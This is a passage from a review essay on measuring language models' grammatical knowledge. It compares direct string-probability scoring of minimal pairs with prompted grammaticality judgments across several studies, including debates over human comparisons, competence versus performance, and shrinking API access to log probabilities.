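The simple question and the instruction both end with the unfinished sentence, so a model can do well by ignoring the request and continuing the sentence. In the complex question, other words come between the sentence and the answer.

For sentence judgment, the researchers asked the models whether "Every child has studied" was a good sentence of English. They compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead of letting the models write freely, then did the same for "Every child have studied".

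For word prediction, the score was the log probability of the correct last word. For the two comparison tasks it was accuracy, with chance at 50%, and the researchers averaged the prompted results over both orders of the options. Prompted sentence judgments needed a different measure, because a model that always answered "Yes" would be right about every grammatical sentence:

balanced accuracy = (share of grammatical sentences given "Yes" + share of ungrammatical sentences given "No") ÷ 2

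Hu and Levy also measured whether the two methods agreed item by item. For each minimal pair, they calculated how strongly each method favoured the grammatical sentence:

direct difference = log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence)

prompted difference = log P("Yes", asked about the grammatical sentence) − log P("Yes", asked about the ungrammatical one)

They then correlated the two differences across all the pairs. A correlation near 1 would mean that prompting strongly favoured the grammatical sentence in the same pairs as direct measurement did. For sentence comparison, they used the probabilities of "1" and "2" in the second formula.

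Three of the six models were versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters. The others were OpenAI's text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. All except text-curie-001 had further training that helps a model follow instructions, so the experiments did not only test base models that could not answer questions. Flan-T5 learned to fill gaps in text rather than to continue it, so the researchers scored a sentence by hiding each word in turn and adding up the log probabilities of the hidden words. This only approximates the sentence's probability.

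### Results and limits

Direct measurement scored best in nearly every combination of model and task. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted words best when given the instruction. Every model that did better than chance was more accurate when it compared two sentences than when it judged them one at a time.

The scoring partly explains why single judgments did badly. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for the grammatical sentence and 0.6 for the ungrammatical one. It favours the right sentence but answers "Yes" to both, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. The direct method would count the same preference as a success, because its score depends only on which number is higher. Sentence comparison is therefore a fairer test of prompting, but direct measurement still generally did better in English.

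The correlations between the two methods, averaged over models and datasets, were as follows.

| Task | Simple question | Instruction | Complex question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Word comparison | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Sentence judgment | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sentence comparison | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Hu and Levy conclude that agreement gets worse as the task and the prompt move away from next-word prediction. The averages broadly fit this, but the models differ widely. In sentence comparison, the correlations for the smallest Flan-T5 and text-curie-001 were around zero or negative, while those for the other four models were between 0.39 and 0.49. The correlations for these four were about as high in sentence comparison as in word comparison, and higher than in sentence judgment. Word prediction is also hard to compare with the other tasks, because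 there Hu and Levy correlated the probabilities of single words rather than differences within pairs. Common words probably score higher than rare ones under either method, which would raise the correlation. It is clearer that the methods often disagree, since even a correlation of 0.49 means that one measure accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other.

In a small trial in Mandarin Chinese, however, prompting text-davinci-003 to compare sentences gave about 80% accuracy, while direct measurement of its probabilities gave only about 60%. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may handle a lone Chinese sentence badly and benefit from the extra Chinese text in the prompt.

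Hu and Levy acknowledge that they tried only three kinds of prompt and a small group of models, none of them chat models, and that outsiders may be unable to reproduce the OpenAI results. They also tested no prompts with demonstrations, so they leave open whether demonstrations would bring prompted answers closer to string probabilities. This may be the most important limit, since a single demonstration had greatly helped GPT-NeoX with tagging.

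Prompting is still useful for open-ended answers, and linguists can use it without much technical skill. They can also use it to ask questions that are hard to express as a comparison of probabilities, such as which of two sentences is more plausible but less well formed.

### Task demands and smaller models

Developmental psychologists have long faced the same problem with children. A child may fail a test because the question is confusing or requires too much memory, obstacles that psychologists call task demands. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know.

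*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) distinguishes task demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make a child's arithmetic test harder, but the test still measures arithmetic. Turning the sums into word problems adds a task demand, because the child must also understand a story. Hu and Frank predicted that such demands would hurt weaker models more than stronger ones, just as they hurt younger children more than older ones.

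They tested 13 open base models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families. They tested grammar both by comparing the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair and by showing the model both sentences, in each order, and asking which was more grammatically correct. They used 650 pairs from BLiMP and a set based on Dentella and colleagues' materials. For word prediction, the models had to supply the last word of short passages, which a reader can predict only after reading the whole passage.

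For grammar, Hu and Frank measured the gap between the methods in log odds:

gap = log[direct accuracy ÷ (1 − direct accuracy)] − log[prompted accuracy ÷ (1 − prompted accuracy)]

Suppose a small model scores 90% directly and 60% when prompted. Its gap in log odds is 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.79. A large model that scores 95% directly and 90% when prompted has a gap of 2.94 − 2.20 = 0.74. Log odds give more weight to differences near 100%, where each further point removes a larger share of the remaining errors.

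Direct measurement generally did better than prompting, and the gap shrank as models grew. The statistical evidence was strong for word prediction (p = 0.005) but barely met the usual 0.05 threshold for grammar (p = 0.046). The Pythia and OLMo models did little better than chance on the grammar prompt at any size, so their gap hardly changed. Hu and Frank found a similar pattern in two reasoning tasks, where they compared writing out an answer with choosing from fixed options, although the effect was significant for only one task.

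The gap between directly measured and prompted predictions also changed during training. Hu and Frank tested OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model at ten stages and found that its directly measured word predictions levelled off early, while its prompted predictions kept improving. A researcher who relied on prompts would conclude that the model learned to predict these words later than it did.

These results are good evidence that a small base model's failed answers don't show that it lacks grammar. They are less informative about modern chat models, because Hu and Frank used one prompt per task and tested no instruction-tuned models, and instruction tuning is meant to remove this kind of obstacle. In some large models, prompting has since outperformed measuring probabilities, and if the gap keeps shrinking, the practical case for avoiding prompts will weaken.

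### Competence and performance

Linguists separate a speaker's competence, their knowledge of a language, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may say "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" and still know that the verb should agree with "keys". Hu and Levy propose that if a similar distinction applies to language models, the probabilities they assign to strings are the natural candidate for competence, and their behaviour when prompted is performance. Roni Katzir had instead argued that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence.

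The proposal fits the fact that demonstrations, or a chance to reason before answering, can correct a model's mistakes. The extra text may only help the model use knowledge it already had. But a demonstration can also teach something new, so an improvement does not prove that the model had the knowledge beforehand.

A model also answers questions by predicting words, so Hu and Levy's distinction is between a sentence on its own and a sentence inside a question. The probability of a text depends on what comes before it. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They measured the probability of the same words after a reworded request for a poem, and after a request to rate the poem. The rewording changed the probability of each word by an average of 0.010,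 and the request for a rating changed it by 0.034. With more prompts the difference was smaller, but it appeared in all five open models they tested. A model therefore has many distributions over strings, and researchers who treat the one for isolated sentences as its competence need to defend that choice.

In the Chinese result, prompting revealed knowledge that string probabilities missed, which suggests that string probabilities don't capture a model's full competence. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) also reports that the two sentences in a minimal pair tend to have similar probabilities overall, which raises doubts about how well string probabilities measure grammar in particular. It seems safer to treat them as another way of finding out what a model knows, often a better one than asking, than as a complete account of its knowledge.

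### Access to probabilities

Researchers can calculate string probabilities for any model they can run themselves, but for commercial models they depend on what the company's interface returns. Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for its chat models. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped returning the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

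As of October 2026, OpenAI's API reference page *Create a model response* lists an option to return log probabilities for text the model writes, but none for text the user supplies. This rules out the standard minimal-pair test, which needs the probability of every word in two sentences chosen by the researcher, including words the model would rarely write. A researcher could still ask whether a sentence is grammatical and read the probability of "Yes", but that is a prompted judgment.

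Some models don't offer even this limited access. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a March 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Reasoning models work through a problem before answering. In January, a user in another thread there, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, had obtained log probabilities from both models by switching their reasoning off.

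Google has moved in a similar direction. Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that Gemini's log probabilities were available for its output tokens and their top alternatives. Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had stopped working for the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews. J_Kvt found in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that it still worked for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Work that follows Hu and Levy's advice therefore uses mostly open models and provides little direct evidence about the strongest commercial ones.

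### Recent comparisons

The minimal-pair method has nevertheless spread from English to Russian, Quebec French and more than a hundred other languages, according to *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026). Wang and colleagues cite Hu and Levy as a reason not to use prompted judgments as a major baseline. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) likewise treats judging a sentence and distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones as separate abilities, but accepts that prompting is useful when a model's probabilities are unavailable.

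In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) tested both methods on 1,444 Ukrainian minimal pairs and 19 open models. Their prompt showed two sentences labelled A and B and asked which followed the norms of standard Ukrainian. They asked about every pair twice, swapping the sentences, and counted how often a model chose the same sentence both times. Picking letters at random would give about 50%. Ten of the models scored below 5%, because they gave the same letter almost regardless of which sentence it labelled.

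| Model | Probabilities, accuracy (%) | Prompted, accuracy (%) | Same sentence in both orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MamayLM 4B, instruction-tuned | 86.8 | 86.7 | 76 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 76.6 | 73.1 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 65.1 | 67.0 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 73.6 | 73.8 | 63 |
| Lapa 12B, instruction-tuned | 88.6 | 98.6 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 80.1 | 84.6 | 19 |
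| Lapa 12B, base | 88.9 | 75.8 | 0 |

Babarytskyi and colleagues compared the methods only for models that chose the same sentence more than 60% of the time. Of the four that qualified, only Gemma 3 4B showed a statistically significant difference, scoring 3.5 points higher with probabilities. This is much weaker support for Hu and Levy's view than Hu and Levy's own English results. The instruction-tuned Lapa model, which fell just below the cut-off, scored 10 points higher when prompted.

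The Gemma 3 12B base model's high prompted score, 84.6%, probably reflects real knowledge of Ukrainian that did not show in its individual answers. The researchers attribute the score to the model's preference for one letter, which seems too harsh. They averaged each model's preference for the correct sentence over both orders, so a constant preference for one letter cancels out. Suppose a model gives A an extra 2 units of log probability and the correct sentence an extra 0.3. The correct sentence then leads by 2.3 when it is A and trails by 1.7 when it is B. The average is a lead of 0.3, so the pair counts as correct even though the model chose A both times. If the base model's score does reflect hidden knowledge, it supports Hu and Levy's central claim, but it also shows that researchers can recover some of that knowledge from the prompt itself.

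The way researchers calculate a sentence's score can matter as much as the choice between the two methods. Averaged over all 19 models, total string probabilities beat prompting by 8 to 12 points on five of the six kinds of pair. The exception was the vocative, the form of a name that Ukrainian uses to address someone, where probabilities scored 15.3% and prompting 32.5%. Vocative forms tend to have more tokens than the ordinary form of the name, which lowers their total probability. When Babarytskyi and colleagues divided each total by the number of tokens, the vocative score rose to 32.3%, almost the same as prompting. But the same correction reduced the score for calques (expressions copied from Russian) from 77.3% to 64.9%, below the prompted score of 68.1%.

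Comparing short answers creates another problem. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), which takes the minimal-pair method beyond grammar, warns that a model may divide its probability between variants of one answer, such as "Paris" and "PARIS". A wrong answer with only one common form could then score higher than either variant. Minimal pairs of complete sentences largely avoid this problem because both sentences are fixed and almost identical.

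Direct measurement has less of an advantage outside grammar. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on scalar inferences, such as concluding from "some of the students passed" that not all of them did. Prompting scored higher in nearly every setting, and in several cases the two methods' scores were uncorrelated or negatively correlated. But the score was the share of inferences a model accepted, so a general tendency to answer "true" would also raise it.

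For grammar too, instruction tuning may be changing how well measuring probabilities works compared with asking. Babarytskyi and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of six multilingual models and found that tuning lowered the accuracy of string probabilities in five. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) also found a consistent fall in English, and suggests that a tuned model's probability for a bare sentence may partly reflect a preference for dialogue style.

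## The case for testing models with the same questions as people

Some linguists would not accept string probabilities as evidence of human-like grammar even if researchers could measure them perfectly. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) start from the way linguists study people, which is to ask them whether sentences are well formed. The answers are reliable enough to show what belongs to the speakers' grammar, even when the speakers never went to school and their language is dying. Someone who has learned the past tense of "eat" will accept "I ate an apple" and reject "I eated an apple", however often they are asked. If a model has human-like grammar, its answers should also be correct and should stay the same when the question is repeated. Dentella and colleagues expected models to be at least as consistent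 as people, because models do not get tired or distracted.

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, add that a low probability does not show that the model recognises an error, because the researcher decides that the less probable sentence is the ungrammatical one. They also see a paradox in Hu and Levy's preference for probabilities over prompts, because researchers credit models with human-like grammar but exempt them from the test that works on humans.

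This argument is about the claim that a model's grammar is human-like. It is less effective against the weaker claim that a model has learned some grammar, since a small child who speaks quite grammatically might also fail the test.

### Eighty sentences, ten times each

For the 2023 study, Dentella and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, on eight constructions. These included agreement across an intervening noun (as in the "keys" sentence), comparatives, adjective order, and words such as "ever" that normally need a negative before them. Each construction had five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences. The researchers asked every model about every sentence ten times, in random order, which gave 800 answers per model. Eighty native English speakers judged the same sentences, also ten times each, but each person saw only one construction.

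Centre embedding, which puts one clause in the middle of another, is especially hard to read. "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack" is grammatical. It means that the clinic had hired the nurse, the nurse admitted the patient, and the patient met Jack. Without "admitted" it would be ungrammatical, because "the nurse" would have no verb.

The models averaged 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Because half the sentences were grammatical, a model's accuracy and its share of "yes" answers together determine how often it accepted grammatical sentences and how often it accepted ungrammatical ones.

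| Model | Accuracy (%) | "Yes" answers (%) | "Yes" to grammatical (%) | "Yes" to ungrammatical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 69 | 51 |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6 | 89.1 | 95 | 84 |
| ChatGPT | 57.0 | 75.0 | 82 | 68 |

Text-davinci-003 accepted almost every sentence, so it did very well on grammatical sentences and terribly on ungrammatical ones. People did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and far better on ungrammatical ones. The models beat chance on ungrammatical sentences only for agreement.

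Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models "are not sensitive to the violations", which is a little too strong. Every model answered "yes" more often to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, by 11 to 18 points. The models were somewhat sensitive to grammar but strongly biased toward one answer.

The researchers measured stability by counting oscillations, which are changes of answer from one presentation of a sentence to the next, and deviations, which are the number of times out of ten that a model gave its less common answer. Five "yes" answers followed by five "no" answers would count as one oscillation but five deviations. The models changed their answer about 22% of the time and averaged 1.84 deviations per sentence. People were more stable on ungrammatical sentences, and their answers became more stable with repetition, while the models' answers did not.

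Taking each model's most common answer to a sentence raised the share of "yes" answers from 74.7% to 85.0% but did not improve accuracy.

It is unclear how much the instability says about grammar. A chatbot normally picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a model has a probability p of answering "yes" each time, and its answers are independent, the chance that two successive answers differ is:

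P(change) = 2 × p × (1 − p)

If a model answers "yes" with probability p, two independent answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time when p is 0.9 and 50% of the time when p is 0.5. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) notes that the temperature determines how stable a model's answers are when the prompt has no demonstrations. At a temperature of zero, the same model would give nearly the same answer every time without knowing any more grammar. Dentella and colleagues used the default settings, so they were largely measuring how unsure the models were between "yes" and "no". That uncertainty is a real difference from people, but it isn't evidence that a model's grammar changes from minute to minute.

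### The exchange in PNAS

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) criticised the study in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, a letter printed in August 2024 in PNAS, the journal that had published the study. They argued that the question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. They turned each test sentence into a minimal pair and compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences. The two davinci models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs for every construction except centre embedding. People also did badly on centre embedding, with 47.1% accuracy.

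People were also more likely to accept a sentence when the models gave it a higher probability relative to its counterpart, with correlations of 0.74 for text-davinci-002 and 0.67 for text-davinci-003. Some of this correlation must arise because people accept the grammatical sentences more often as a group and models give them higher probabilities, so it is weaker evidence that people and models agree about the finer differences.

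Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. On sentences with reflexive pronouns, people fell into two groups: one followed the key and the other accepted every sentence, perhaps because some speakers use "themselves" for a single person. 43% of participants also accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had marked as ungrammatical. Dentella and colleagues mostly attributed people's errors to lapses such as fatigue, but Hu and colleagues think many of these people speak a slightly different English.

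Hu and colleagues' last point may be the most damaging, because it uses the prompting method that Dentella and colleagues defend. In the original study, people had to press C for correct or N for not correct, while the models could give any response. When Hu and colleagues gave the models exactly the same instructions as the people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. Both davinci models still scored near chance, but the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants.

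*Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) objected that this was an easier standard for machines. People had judged one sentence at a time, whereas the models only had to rank the two sentences in a minimal pair, and more than half of the sentences were new. The reply instead looked for the single cut-off in string probability that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. It classified only 60% of sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, almost the same as the prompted scores.

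But a cut-off like this could fail even for a model with perfect grammar, because length and rare words also lower a sentence's probability. The result shows that raw string probability cannot serve as a grammaticality judgment, but not that the models confused good sentences with bad ones. Leivada and colleagues argue more convincingly that people do not need a second sentence for comparison, and that Hu and colleagues compared people's judgments with a different kind of measurement taken from the models.

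Dentella and colleagues also found some generous scoring in the new prompting data. One model had answered, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and Hu and colleagues had counted this as a C. The complaint is fair, but the reply by Dentella and colleagues gives no corrected scores. Their own follow-up, which tested GPT-4 in September 2023 on four of the original constructions, also found that it did better than people overall, scoring 80.3% against their 76.1%.

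Hu and colleagues did not address the unstable answers. Leivada and colleagues did not respond to the evidence that speakers disagree about some of the sentences, or explain why the "yes" bias mostly disappeared under the human instructions.

### Experts and ordinary speakers

Goldberg and colleagues pursued the dispute over the answer key further by asking 120 people to rate seven sentences from 1 (least grammatical) to 7 (most grammatical). The sentences came from *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023), where earlier GPT models had mostly disagreed with the experts' labels. Goldberg and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to rate newly written sentences with the same features, first with the same instructions and then as "professional linguists" would. The table shows four of the seven.

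| Sentence shown to people | Experts' label | People's average | GPT-4o, same instructions | GPT-4o, as a linguist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the drawers are on the table. | Ungrammatical | 4.71 | 2 | 2 |
| More people have been to Russia than I have. | Ungrammatical | 4.85 | 5 | 6 |
| The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack. | Grammatical | 1.44 | 3 | 7 |
| The doctor the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack. | Ungrammatical | 1.71 | 5 | 7 |

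For five of the seven sentences, people's average rating fell on the opposite side of the scale from the experts' label. People rated the centre embedding with a missing verb slightly higher than the complete one. The sentence about Russia is a comparative illusion, which sounds fine until the reader tries to work out what it compares. Most people evidently accept it, so a model that also accepts it is wrong by the experts' standard but matches most people's judgement.

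Asking people and models the same question is reasonable, but equal treatment is harder to apply because researchers must also decide whether to score both against ordinary speakers' judgments or against linguistic theory. When asked to answer as a linguist, GPT-4o matched the theory on five of the seven sentences, but it still gave the sentence with the missing verb the highest possible rating.

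The comprehension study by Dentella and colleagues raised a similar problem of fairness. It described, for example, Mary kissing several people, and then asked whether Mary was kissed. The expected answer was "no". People had scored about 90% on the test, and GPT-4 had scored 81%. Goldberg and colleagues repeated it with 120 people, who scored 85.2% when they could reread the description and 73.0% when they couldn't. Goldberg and colleagues consider the version without rereading more natural, but a model still has the whole description available when it answers, so the version with rereading seems the fairer comparison. GPT-4 scored lower than people in that comparison, but OpenAI's later o1 model answered every question correctly.

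### Katzir's argument about competence

Roni Katzir gives a reason to take a model's errors more seriously than a person's. Someone who misunderstands "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" has usually run out of working memory. They know how centre embedding works, and with more time they often get the sentence right. Katzir argues that a model has no such gap between competence and performance, so when it misreads a sentence, its knowledge must be wrong.

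His evidence came from GPT-3.5, which could not identify who did what in a sentence like this and did no better when he told it to think longer. He also argues that models can't distinguish what is correct from what is likely. Given "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday", ChatGPT preferred the ungrammatical next word "are" to "destroys", which is odd but grammatical. Katzir still relied on both distinctions in slides for a January 2026 talk (Katzir, 2026).

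Hardt (2025), in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, considers the same possibility and reaches a conclusion more favourable to models. A model free of human memory limits might come closer than people do to pure competence. People have great difficulty with more than one level of centre embedding, but GPT-4 was highly accurate even at three or four. The poster for the paper reports this accuracy for prompts with five examples, which makes the result hard to interpret, since examples can teach a model as well as reveal what it already knows.

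Written reasoning is a better test of Katzir's argument, since nobody gives the model any new information about the sentence. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, wrote 360 sentences with between one and six levels of centre embedding and asked questions about who did what. Half the sentences were plausible. The other half had the same structure but described unlikely events, such as a mailman seating a waiter, so a model could not guess the answers from what usually happens. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning off and on. At six levels, it scored as follows.

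| Questions | Sentences | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (who did what) | Plausible | 80.9 | 94.6 |
| Easy (who did what) | Implausible | 43.0 | 91.9 |
| Medium (structure) | Plausible | 55.7 | 84.1 |
| Medium (structure) | Implausible | 57.4 | 71.0 |
| Hard (chains of events) | Plausible | 18.0 | 58.8 |
| Hard (chains of events) | Implausible | 15.6 | 60.8 |

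Without reasoning, Claude evidently relied on plausibility, scoring 38 points lower on the easy questions when the sentences were implausible. With reasoning, the gap was less than 3 points. If Claude's first answers had directly reflected its competence, more time should not have helped this much. Katzir's claim does not hold for language models in general, though it may have been a fair description of GPT-3.5.

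A defender of Katzir could reply that training taught Claude an explicit procedure for untangling clauses, which is different from knowing the grammar. That may be true, but people also untangle these sentences by rereading them and matching nouns to verbs, and Katzir counts their eventual success as evidence of competence. The defender would need a reason to treat the two cases differently.

Reasoning can also introduce errors. On implausible sentences with one level of embedding, it lowered Claude's score on the medium questions from 95.0% to 82.5%. When asked to count the people or things in a sentence, Claude and DeepSeek sometimes reached the right number in their reasoning and then rejected it. These look more like performance errors than gaps in knowledge. The same study's comparison with people is too small to help much, because only three people answered questions about each sentence.

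*Explain-then-Process* (2025) gave models a different kind of help, an explanation of the relevant grammar rule before they judged a sentence. This improved judgments on constructions that had been difficult for GPT-4o, sometimes where reasoning alone had failed. The improvement is weaker evidence against Katzir, because the explanation may have supplied the rule that the model lacked.

### How newer models do

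Stronger models have since improved on the near-chance accuracy of 2023. In the follow-up by Dentella and colleagues, GPT-4 judged 93.5% of the grammatical sentences correctly and an implied 67% or so of the ungrammatical ones. It was more accurate than people on the grammatical sentences but less accurate on the ungrammatical ones. The researchers say it lacked the "yes" bias of the earlier models, but by these scores it still answered "yes" about 63% of the time. It changed its answer 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.6% for people, a difference that was not statistically significant. The original sentences were already online by then, so GPT-4 might have seen them in training.

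*Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (Johnsen, 2025) asked GPT-4 and a Llama 3 model to rate newly written sentences from 1 to 5. Some had parasitic gaps, as in "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in?", where a single question phrase completes two clauses. Adding "it" after "to" makes the sentence ungrammatical. In English, GPT-4's ratings separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences almost perfectly. On questions like "Which book did John read and Mary review?", it gave the expected rating 83% of the time in English but only 29% in Norwegian. Johnsen took the expected ratings from linguistic theory and did not collect new ones from people, so these results show agreement with linguists rather than ordinary speakers.

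*Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) found almost the reverse of the old "yes" bias in o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences in one list, but also three of the five grammatical ones. The sample is tiny, and the answer key is debatable. One of the supposedly grammatical sentences was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which makes sense only if Saul is a prize, and many people would probably reject it too. The model did worse on degrees of acceptability, placing only one of ten borderline sentences in the "partially acceptable" category.

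Models still often favour "yes" or "no" regardless of the question, but which word they favour varies. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared neutral A-or-B questions with yes-or-no versions on five models, including GPT-4o. In English, the yes-or-no wording increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models strongly favour "yes" and others "no", even among reasoning models. Reasoning can reduce the bias. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one measure of it for Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.318 without reasoning to 0.040 with maximum reasoning, though a little reasoning did not reduce it in Claude Sonnet 5. None of these three studies tested grammar, but a bias towards one word would also distort grammar judgments.

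Answers have probably become more stable too. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) asked four open models to rate the acceptability of "if" sentences five times each. The consistency of the ratings, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.75 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 0.92 for one with 70 billion, and 0.98 for a Qwen model with 72 billion.

Some specific errors persisted longer than the general ones. GPT-4o and o3-mini-high both accepted comparative illusions, as most people do, and centre-embedded sentences with a missing verb. When Murphy and colleagues asked o3-mini-high to draw a tree for "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", it added a second "met" that was not in the sentence.

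## What prompted answers should be checked against

When a model rejects a grammatical sentence, a linguist can show that the answer is wrong about English. It is harder to show that the answer misrepresents what the model has learned, because that requires a better measure of what it has learned. Hu and Levy used string probabilities as this measure, and Wang and colleagues favour activations. Critics have serious objections to both.

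### Messages and errors

Noam Chomsky pointed out in 1957 that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical although hardly anyone would say it. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues explain why probabilities can still reveal something about grammar. Their theory starts with a person who has a message to express. Some messages are far more common than others. The person usually expresses the message grammatically but sometimes makes an error. The probability of a sentence adds up every way of arriving at it:

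P(sentence) = Σ P(message) × P(error or no error, given the message) × P(sentence, given both)

The sum runs over all messages, with and without an error. The theory assumes that each message has only one grammatical sentence, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as different messages. It also assumes that errors are rare and about equally likely whatever the message. The sum then reduces to two approximations:

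log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message) + log P(error)

P(error) is the chance of the particular error in the sentence. If two sentences share a message, subtracting one sentence's line from the other's removes the message and leaves only the error.

The paper's example combines "the" or "a" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges", which gives eight strings, three of them grammatical. On Earth, people mention the moon more often than a moon, and several moons least of all. The table adds invented figures, in which the three messages occur 10,000, 1,000 and 5 times in a million sentences and each particular error has a one-in-a-thousand chance.

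| String | Grammatical | Most likely message | Times per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | Yes | The moon | 10,000 |
| A moon emerges | Yes | A moon | 1,000 |
| The moons emerge | Yes | Several moons | 5 |
| The moon emerge | No | The moon | 10 |
| The moons emerges | No | The moon | 10 |
| A moon emerge | No | A moon | 1 |
| A moons emerges | No | A moon | 1 |
| A moons emerge | No | Several moons | 0.006 |

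"The moon emerges" is 1,000 times as common as "The moon emerge", and "A moon emerges" is 1,000 times as common as "A moon emerge". The two messages differ tenfold in frequency, but the ratio is the same because it depends only on the error. When two strings carry different messages, the more common one may be the ungrammatical one. "The moon emerge", for example, is twice as common as the grammatical "The moons emerge". Hu, Wilcox and colleagues measured the surprisal of eight such strings under GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of probability, so it is higher for less expected text. GPT-2 also gave "The moon emerge" a lower surprisal than "The moons emerge".

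"The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" differ by one letter, and the paper counts them as one of seven minimal pairs among the eight strings. But its definition also requires both sentences to express the same message, and most readers would take "The moon emerge" to be about one moon. A small difference in wording therefore doesn't guarantee that the effect of the message cancels out when the sentences are compared. The "keys" example has a mild form of this problem, since "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" could also be a slip for a sentence about one key.

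### Testing the theory

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested three predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Mandarin Chinese. For English, they used GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

If both sentences in a pair carry the same message, their log probabilities should be correlated across pairs. They were, and the correlation was weaker when the two sentences differed more in meaning. This only weakly supports the theory, because sentences that share nearly all their words would have similar probabilities under almost any theory.

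The theory also predicts that the difference in log probability within a pair tracks the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences. It did in both languages. The match was worse in English for pairs with less similar meanings, as predicted, but there was no clear effect in Chinese. These results are more informative because people rated each sentence by itself on a seven-point scale instead of picking the better of two.

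Finally, probabilities should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once the pairs are broken up. The researchers measured separation by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, which is 0.5 for guessing. AUC never exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency, although the models scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of the original pairs.

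As the theory predicts, the single cut-off that Leivada, Günther and Dentella tried in PNAS failed. No cut-off could work for sentences of unlimited length, because for any ungrammatical sentence there are infinitely many longer grammatical ones with lower probabilities. But a model with poor grammar would also separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences badly, so the result removes an objection but doesn't show that the models know the rules.

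### Other reasons for surprise

A month before that paper, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) had raised a different objection to minimal pairs in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. If the sentences in a test differ only in grammar, any difference in surprisal will look like a response to grammar. They compare this to judging how salty a dish is by the taster's face. The method works if every dish is either fine or too salty, but the taster might also grimace at too much oregano.

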